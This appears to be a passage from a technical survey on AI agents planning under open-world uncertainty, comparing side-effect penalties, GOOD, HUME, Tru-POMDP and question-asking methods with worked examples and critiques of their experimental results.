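Suppose the agent is told to fetch the prize, for a reward of 10, and its two auxiliary goals are having the prize and keeping the doors shut. Opening the door changes the first value from 9 to 10 and the second from 0 to −20, an average change of 10.5. With λ = 1, opening scores −0.5, so the agent leaves the door shut. This avoids the loss of 20 if the person wanted the door shut, but a person who wanted the prize gets nothing. With λ = 0.5, opening scores 4.75, so the agent opens the door whichever person it is serving. No value of λ makes the agent behave differently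 for the two people, because the penalty is the same for both.

The choice of auxiliary goals matters. If the designer leaves out the goal of keeping the doors shut, the penalty with λ = 1 is only 1, so the agent opens the door. The basic penalty counts changes in either direction, so it discourages an agent from gaining a useful ability as well as losing one.

Preserving options makes more sense if the agent will learn the goal later. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) analyses side-effect penalties using a "delayed specification" assistance game, in which the agent learns the true reward function after some time. In the solution, the agent trades off expected reward against its ability to pursue a range of possible goals later.

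In the two-door problem, waiting is worth 5 × 0.9^*t* if the person will reveal the goal after *t* steps, and 0 if the person never reveals it. Waiting three steps is worth 3.6, slightly more than the 3.5 from asking at once, but waiting four is worth only 3.3. The simplified model in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* also lets the person communicate an entire reward function in a single turn. Few people could do that even when the goal is just a cup of coffee.

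### Goals in open-ended language

People often work out what they want during a conversation. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks a shopping agent for cake ingredients, then specifies a vanilla cake for 12, and later adds that it must be dairy-free. A standard assistance game has one fixed goal from a list written in advance. The paper's Open-Universe Assistance Game instead has a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change. It adapts the open-universe POMDPs of Srivastava and colleagues, replacing their unknown number of objects with an unknown number of goals.

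Exact belief updates are impractical when a goal can be any sentence, so Ma and colleagues use language models to approximate them. Their method, GOOD (GOals from Open-ended Dialogue), works as follows:

1. After each exchange, a language model proposes new sets of goals or revises old ones, including goals that the person has only implied.
2. The method removes sets that have become unlikely or irrelevant.
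3. In the probabilistic version, a language model compares pairs of sets and decides which is likelier, given the conversation. A win adds two points to one set's wins and two to the other's losses.
4. A language model chooses whether to act or continue the conversation, based on the sets that have scored well enough.

Each set starts with one point for wins and one for losses. To qualify for action, at least 85% of its points must be wins and its estimated variance must be low enough. Three straight wins give 7 points out of 8, or 87.5%, which is enough. A loss in the next comparison reduces this to 70%.

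This score measures how often a set beats its rivals, not how likely it is to be right, so a wrong set could qualify by beating worse ones. The language model can also judge both sets unlikely, which counts as a loss for both and gives some protection against a bad list.

Ma and colleagues tested the ranking separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the candidates included the correct answer, pairwise comparison ranked it first every time, while asking a model for the most likely candidate or for probabilities succeeded 56% to 63% of the time. When a language model had to generate the candidates itself, pairwise comparison was right only 33% of the time, no better than answering the question directly. In this test, producing the right candidate was therefore much harder than ranking it first.

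The main experiments covered grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and programming. In every domain, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat agents that used the full conversation or a summary of it, at a slightly higher cost per round. This is a fairly weak result, because Ma and colleagues tried seven configurations of GOOD and only one of each baseline. GOOD also scored much higher on interpretability, but they expected this because the scoring penalised agents that showed no explicit goals.

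Language models played the users and judged most of the results. In a small check, human ratings of the final shopping carts and robot actions correlated strongly with the model's ratings. But each simulated user followed a fixed written profile, so the experiments mainly tested whether the agent could draw out existing preferences, not whether it could adapt to changing ones.

The framework still assumes that people can put their goals into words, and GOOD depends on a language model to propose the goals they leave out. The reward also counts every satisfied goal equally. If a person is allergic to dairy and prefers a certain brand of flour, a cart with that flour and a pint of milk scores the same as a cart with the wrong flour and no dairy.

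## Can the agent generate or ask for the knowledge it lacks?

An agent can fill some gaps in its knowledge by asking a language model what might be true and checking the answer, or by asking a person. Both methods work best when someone has already named the kind of thing that is missing. In Ma and colleagues' conversations with simulated users, a language model proposed goals that the user had only implied. A robot can use the same approach for objects, properties and the effects of actions, and it can often check a guess by going to look.

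### Turning guesses into hypotheses

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, present a method called HUME. The robot starts with a map of the furniture and appliances, and a list of skills such as opening, picking up and pressing, each with its preconditions and effects. It doesn't know where the smaller objects are, what properties they have or what some of the buttons do. HUME works as follows:

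1. A language model translates the instruction into a logical goal. A request for a hot veggie burger at a desk becomes a search for some object that is a burger, is veggie, is hot and is at a desk.
2. The robot compares this goal with its model and lists what the model lacks, such as a burger and the properties "veggie" and "hot". The language model sorts the missing properties into fixed attributes ("veggie") and states that an action can change ("hot").
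3. The language model proposes hypotheses that would fill the gaps. For example, there may be a burger in the fridge, it may be veggie, and the microwave may heat whatever is inside it.
4. A classical planner finds a plan that reaches the goal if the hypotheses are true. The plan includes actions that check them.
5. The robot follows the plan. Object detectors check whether an object is there, and a vision-language model answers questions about its properties and about the effects of actions.
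6. A confirmed hypothesis becomes a fact in the robot's model. If a check fails, the language model receives the history so far and proposes an alternative, and the robot plans again.

Each hypothesis comes with the conditions under which the robot can check it. The robot must be at the open fridge to see whether there is a burger inside, and must hold the burger to read the label. These conditions become preconditions of the checking action, so the planner must first bring the robot to the right place. A hypothesis can also depend on another. For example, the burger can be veggie only if it exists.

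Every hypothesis is true, false or unknown, with no probabilities. The planner assumes that each check will succeed, much as Bonet and Geffner's planner chooses the sensor readings that favor its plan. To discourage the robot from relying on guesses, Xiao and colleagues set the cost of an action at 10 if it involves an object with an unverified hypothesis, and at 1 otherwise. Suppose the robot has to put a smiley-face mug in the fridge, and a check costs 1. Leaving travel aside, picking up a mug, checking its pattern and putting it down costs 10 + 1 + 1 = 12. Without the check, picking it up and putting it down costs 10 + 10 = 20, so the planner includes the check.

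This penalty stands in for the value of information and is much easier to compute, but it is the same for a likely guess and an unlikely one. It also doesn't depend on the harm a mistake would do, so serving a fish burger to someone with a fish allergy counts the same as serving it to someone who prefers chicken.

The penalty also gives the robot no reason to check a fact after the last action that depends on it, such as whether a switch turned off the light. The designer can fix this by making the goal require the robot to verify every hypothesis. But if the language model supplies no checking condition, HUME assumes the hypothesis is true. One example in the model's prompt omits the condition for the guess that a toaster toasts whatever is put on it.

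### What checking adds

Xiao and colleagues compared six methods, which combine two kinds of planner with three ways of treating missing facts. They used GPT-4.1 wherever a method required a language model.

In the first test, the robot had to stack blocks and process some of them with machines such as stoves and freezers. Half the machines had no label, and the robot could see a block's state only while holding it. The second test used eight household tasks in five simulated houses, which contained 52 objects and 34 locations on average. The third used five tasks in a real home, with three attempts at each. The table gives success rates:

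| Planner | Missing facts | Blocks and machines | Simulated houses | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | No hypotheses | 28% | 31% | 27% |
| Language model | Hypotheses treated as facts | 36% | 49% | 27% |
| Language model | Hypotheses treated as uncertain | 69% | 57% | 87% |
| Classical | No hypotheses | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Classical | Hypotheses treated as facts | 42% | 65% | 27% |
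| Classical | Hypotheses treated as uncertain (HUME) | 87% | 82% | 93% |

The classical planner cannot succeed without hypotheses, because its goal includes things missing from its model. Xiao and colleagues write that planners without hypotheses "consistently fail", but the language model solved more than a quarter of the problems without hypotheses.

Treating the hypotheses as uncertain helped both planners in all three tests, which is good evidence that the benefit doesn't depend on the type of planner. On the real robot, it raised the classical planner's successes from 4 to 14 out of 15 attempts. Generating hypotheses without checking them did not help the language-model planner there.

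The size of the improvement on the real robot is partly due to the choice of tasks, which all included a decoy. In one, the robot needed a zero-sugar drink, but there were three similar cans, and the one in the fridge, where it looked first, was a different drink. There was also a fish burger in the fridge and a chicken burger on the kitchen island. A robot that acts on its first guess will often pick up the wrong object in such a home. The benefit was smaller in the simulated houses, where some tasks, such as taking a fork to the dining table, didn't specify any property to check.

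A second measure multiplies each success by the ratio of the shortest possible path to the path taken. On the real robot, the classical planner that treated guesses as facts scored 0.27, the same as its success rate. It therefore took the shortest path whenever it succeeded, presumably because its first guess was right. HUME scored 0.86 with a success rate of 0.93, so the ratio averaged about 92% in its successful runs, compared with 71% in the simulated houses. With HUME, the robot sometimes had to search several places, but it could recover from a wrong guess.

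One of the real tasks was to throw away a bowl with a blue floral pattern and turn off the living-room light. The robot found no bowl on the kitchen island, so it tried the counter, rejected the first bowl it picked up and threw away the second. It then pressed one of two light switches, went to the living room and saw that the light was still on, so it went back and pressed the other switch.

In a separate demonstration, a robot had to set a microwave to defrost food for 40 seconds. It guessed that each press of a button would add 10 seconds, saw that a press added only 5, and corrected its model. With its original guess, it would have pressed the button four times and set the timer to 20 seconds.

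Most of HUME's remaining failures on the real robot came from the checks. The vision-language model sometimes mistook the fish burger for the chicken one, and the robot then heated and served it. Xiao and colleagues found that the robot's grip could hide what it needed to see, such as the red button on a remote control. The robot turned each object to photograph it from four angles but did not account for the check when choosing its grip.

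The language-model planners also made simpler errors, such as trying to pick something up with a full gripper, which newer language models might make less often. In the real-robot tests, the researchers repeated failed movements until they worked and reset the scene by hand after accidents such as dropped objects, so the results measure planning rather than the reliability of the whole system.

### Why the search is cheaper, and what it gives up

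Xiao and colleagues explain that HUME saves computation by separating the choice of hypotheses from the search for a plan. Suppose there are *m* unknown facts with *k* possible values each, *b* possible actions and *d* steps to plan. They estimate that planning directly under uncertainty takes (*b* × *k*^*m*)^*d* work, while trying one set of hypotheses at a time takes *k*^*m* × *b*^*d*. With three facts, four values, five actions and four steps, the first figure is about 10 billion and the second is 40,000.

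Planning directly under uncertainty, however, gives a policy that allows for every answer the robot might get, whereas each of HUME's plans allows for only one. If the check fails, the robot has to be able to start again from wherever it is. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a robot that goes through an unfamiliar door to check a hypothesis and finds that it cannot open the door from the other side. Their method does not handle such dead ends, which also invalidate the guarantee for Brafman and Shani's planner.

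On the real robots, planning took only 7.6% of the total time for each task. In a simulated test, generating or revising hypotheses took 7.6 seconds per round, and finding a plan took 0.25 seconds.

The two-door problem shows the effect of treating a check as certain. Suppose HUME first guesses that the prize is on the left. If a look confirms this, it opens the left door. If not, it guesses that the prize is on the right and looks again. If the second look indicates the left door, HUME has rejected both guesses, and we assume it gives up. It earns 3.77 on average, compared with 4.52 for the best policy and 3.95 for the memoryless rule. HUME needs one look to accept its first guess but two to accept the alternative, even though looks are equally reliable for both doors.

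If the prize is behind a hatch and each look indicates a door at random, HUME has an advantage over an agent with a belief over two doors, which can never consider a hatch. HUME still opens a wrong door three times out of four, but in the remaining quarter of cases both hypotheses fail and the language model has to propose something else, which might be a hatch.

### A belief built by a language model

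*Tru-POMDP* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model's guesses to build a probabilistic belief. It is designed for vague requests such as "prepare the kitchen for a party", where the robot doesn't know which objects the person wants or which cupboards they are in.

The method builds the belief in three stages. The language model first proposes several sets of objects that would satisfy the request, each with a confidence score. It then chooses where each object should go. Finally, for each object the robot cannot see, it proposes several closed cupboards or drawers that might contain it, again with confidence scores. Each combination of a goal and one possible location for each unseen object becomes a particle, weighted in proportion to the product of its scores.

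For example, suppose the language model gives oatmeal a score of 0.8 and cereal 0.2 as the breakfast a person wants. It puts the oatmeal in the pantry with a score of 0.9 and in a drawer with 0.1, and considers the cereal equally likely to be in the drawer or a cabinet. The four particles are then:

| Wanted food | Hiding place | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Oatmeal | Pantry | 0.72 |
| Oatmeal | Drawer | 0.08 |
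| Cereal | Drawer | 0.10 |
| Cereal | Cabinet | 0.10 |

If the robot opens the pantry and finds no oatmeal, Tru-POMDP deletes the first particle and checks the total weight of the other three, which here is 0.28. If the total is below a threshold (Tang and colleagues give 0.3 as an example), it prompts the language model for new hypotheses based on everything that has happened so far. The three old particles keep their combined weight of 0.28, and the new ones share the remaining 0.72. An ordinary belief update would instead rescale the three old weights to add up to 1.

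Tru-POMDP therefore decides when to extend its list of hypotheses by using their total weight before rescaling, which an ordinary belief update discards. Tang and colleagues describe their belief tracking as rigorously Bayesian. This is true of the deletion step but not of the refill, which divides exactly the weight that the old hypotheses lost among the new ones, something Bayes' rule does not require.

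The planner then runs a tree search over the belief, similar in purpose to POMCP's. The set of possible actions changes with the particles, so when the language model proposes a new object, the search can include picking it up. The search uses a short program that a language model wrote in advance to estimate what happens beyond the edge of the tree. The program contains no information about the particular task, and running it is far faster than calling a language model during every simulation.

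### How much the belief helped

Tang and colleagues tested Tru-POMDP on 300 tasks in five simulated kitchens with up to 29 closed storage spaces. Each task had 20 objects, of which two to eight were targets and the rest were distractors. All methods used GPT-4.1 and had ten minutes of planning time per task.

ReAct and Reflexion, in which a language model chose the actions directly, succeeded in fewer than 20% of the tasks with three or more target objects. With a fuller description of the task, they reached around 40%. Tru-POMDP had higher success rates and rewards than either method, even with the fuller description, and used the fewest language-model tokens. Another method, which called a language model throughout its tree search, ran out of time on every task, so its result is weak evidence of how well it would plan with more time.

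The tests that removed one part of Tru-POMDP at a time are more informative:

- When the planner kept only the single most likely hypothesis, performance fell substantially. Both versions used the same language model and the same kind of search, so this is fairly direct evidence that keeping several possibilities helps.
- When one request to the language model produced all the particles, instead of three stages of requests, the result was even worse than with a single hypothesis. A belief full of poor guesses can be less useful than one good guess.
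- When the language model received the belief and chose the next action itself, rewards and success rates were the lowest of all. The agent still had a belief, but it had no search to work out what to do with it.
- When the language model generated a new belief at every step, planning took up to three times as long, and performance suffered on the hardest tasks.

The comparison between several hypotheses and one is cleaner than most comparisons between the two families, but the kitchens probably made guessing easier than in a real home. GPT-4o helped generate the tasks and set the objects' likely locations, which GPT-4.1 then had to guess. Two models from the same company may well produce similar locations, such as a tea drawer for tea, while a real household may keep its tea somewhere less predictable, such as an old biscuit tin.

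The robot also received feedback that most owners would not provide. Its prompt listed the wrong arrangements it had already tried and the objects already in their correct places, which were labeled as checked by a human. The robot could therefore learn what the person wanted partly by trial and error. Without such feedback, it would have to infer the goal from the original request, or ask.

Tang and colleagues assume that perception is perfect, actions always work, and the locations of different objects are independent. They leave unknown properties to future work. Their robot can consider a kind of food that nobody listed in advance, but unlike HUME, it cannot consider whether that food is hot. Xiao and colleagues cite Tru-POMDP but do not compare against it, so there is no direct test of whether its probabilities would help on their tasks.

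### When the confidence scores are wrong

Xiao and colleagues chose not to use probabilities because language models do not yet supply reliable ones for the facts they generate. Tru-POMDP uses the language model's confidence scores anyway. Such scores are calibrated if, for example, 90% of the guesses with a score of 90% are right.

Calibration matters less when the agent only has to decide where to look first, but it can still change that decision when some places take longer to check than others. If two cupboards are equally easy to reach, a robot that assigns one a 90% chance of holding the object when the true chance is 60% still starts with the right one. Now suppose the more likely cupboard is across the room and takes 30 steps to check, while the nearby one takes 5. Using the 90% figure, the robot calculates an average of 30.5 steps if it starts with the distant cupboard and 32 if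 it starts with the nearby one, so it goes to the distant one first. With the true probability of 60%, that order takes 32 steps on average, while the other takes 23.

The robot wastes some effort but still finds what it needs. In Tru-POMDP's tests, completing a task earned a reward of 1,000, and opening a container, including travel, reduced the reward by at most 32. An extra search was therefore worth making if it raised the chance of success by more than about 3 percentage points, so rough probabilities are good enough for many decisions of this kind.

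They are not good enough for deciding when the robot should stop checking and take an action it cannot undo. HUME's three-way labels do not solve this, because a vision-language model's answer changes "unknown" to "true" however unclear the picture is. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their robot may be too optimistic when a decision involves risk. Language models may also keep a plausible guess after evidence has ruled it out, as some did in Huang and colleagues' tests. HUME and Tru-POMDP reduce this danger by keeping a record of failed guesses outside the language model.

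### Asking a person

A person can supply facts that no sensor can reveal, including what they want. Fang and colleagues' method is designed to choose which questions to ask. It represents the agent's ignorance as a family of MDPs that share the same states and actions but differ in their descriptor, a vector that fixes the transitions and rewards. One entry might give the reward for collecting an unfamiliar object. The agent knows which entries the descriptor has but not all of their values.

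Some gaps in the agent's knowledge are not worth asking about. Fang and colleagues measure a gap's importance by how much the values of actions vary across the possible descriptors. In the version of the two-door problem where the agent doesn't know the person's wish, opening the door is worth either 10 or −20, so the variance is 225. A descriptor entry for the door's colour would produce a variance of zero, so the agent would not ask about it.

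The variance of an action's value is a reasonable guide to which question the agent should ask, but it doesn't always match the value of the answer. Suppose that opening a door is worth either 10 or 30, with equal probability, and waiting is worth 0. The variance is 100, but the agent should open the door in either case, so the answer would not help it. If opening a second door is equally likely to be worth 3 or −3, the variance is 9, but knowing the answer is worth 1.5 on average because the agent can avoid the loss. An agent that ranked the two questions by variance would ask about the first door first, even though only the answer about the second would help it.

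The method arranges yes-or-no questions in a tree, in which each answer narrows the range of possible descriptors. Ten questions can distinguish up to 1,024 cases, but only if each one splits the remaining cases in half. Narrowing each of five numerical entries to an eighth of its original range takes three questions per entry, or 15 in all. If each question carried a penalty of 1 in the two-door problem, an agent that asked all 15 before collecting its reward of 10 would end with a discounted total of −5.9. The agent therefore has to stop asking when the remaining uncertainty no longer justifies another question.

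Fang and colleagues also bound how much return the agent can lose because of the gaps that remain in its knowledge. In general, if the agent's estimate of its total reward is within ε of the truth for every policy, the policy it chooses may be up to ε worse than estimated and the best policy up to ε better, so the agent loses at most 2ε. If only the rewards are uncertain, and each is off by at most δ, then ε is at most δ/(1 − γ). With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the agent loses at most 2, and a question that halves every remaining error halves this limit.

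This reasoning works only if the true problem belongs to the family.

Fang and colleagues test their method in MiniGrid (a set of simple grid worlds), Pacman, and Isaac (a robot simulator). Their baselines include no methods from either family, so the most useful baseline to add would be a belief-based agent that has the same range of descriptors and can ask the same questions.

### What an answer is worth

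In the original two-door problem, the agent could ask a person who knows where the prize is instead of looking repeatedly. After a truthful answer, it would open the correct door at the next step, which is worth 9 after discounting. Looking is worth 4.52 in total, so the agent should accept a penalty of up to 4.48 for asking, more than four times the penalty for a look.

People also make mistakes. When the agent did not know the person's wish, asking was worth 3.5, assuming the answer was correct. If the answer is right only 85% of the time, asking once is worth about 1.5, and below about 74% the agent does better leaving the doors shut. Asking again may not help much, because someone who misunderstood a question the first time will probably misunderstand it again, whereas the errors in the agent's looks were independent.

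An agent that might cause irreversible harm has more reason to ask. A policy that is safe 99.9% of the time at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a catastrophe. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and co-authors (2025) study an agent that tries to maximise its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe and can consult a mentor. They prove that, in general, any such agent must either keep asking at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually.

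Plaut and co-authors also prove a more hopeful result, that an agent can do nearly as well as its mentor while the rate at which it asks for help falls towards zero. This holds if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn by standard methods and the agent can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent also needs its mentor less and less, but it requires a full Bayesian belief over possible worlds. Plaut and co-authors' agent needs a way to tell whether a new situation resembles one the mentor has already dealt with.

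### Where the closed world has moved

The robot that delivers 3D-printed parts is a good test of these methods because its model has no concept of temperature. If someone tells it to take a part to a worker and doesn't mention heat, HUME compares the goal with its model, finds nothing missing, and delivers the hot part. Xiao and colleagues state that the instruction must name any missing concept. If the instruction asked for a *cool* part, HUME would notice the missing property and could guess that coolant provides it, though an ordinary camera might not be able to confirm the guess.

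Tru-POMDP would fail for a different reason: its particles contain only goals and object locations. Fang and colleagues' agent would ask about temperature only if the descriptor had an entry for it. An agent that asks for help in unfamiliar situations would not ask either, because it could not tell a hot part from the cool parts it had delivered safely before.

These methods relax the closed-world assumption but do not remove it. Tru-POMDP does not need a list of objects, because the language model can suggest any object it has a name for. HUME can also add properties and effects that its designers never wrote down. This improves on planners that need every property in advance.

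But the designer still decides what kinds of hypothesis the language model may propose, and HUME's set of skills never grows. The real robot's object detector also searched for only a finite list of object types. If the robot needs an object that isn't on that list, the language model may propose the right location, but the detector may still fail to confirm that the object is there.

The language model could probably state that freshly printed parts can be hot, but nothing in the method prompts it to. A designer could add a prompt before each action asking what might go wrong, but the model might return a long list of remote possibilities, and the robot would have to check or ignore each one. HUME avoids this by generating only hypotheses that the goal seems to require.

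Xiao and colleagues suggest two ways to extend it. The robot could look for missing concepts when an action fails, and it could take hypotheses from people, manuals and its own past experience as well as from a language model. If it relied on failures, the delivery robot would have to hand over at least one hot part before it started looking for the missing concept. If it also took hypotheses from people, the worker could warn it in advance, but only if the robot let them mention something it had not asked about.
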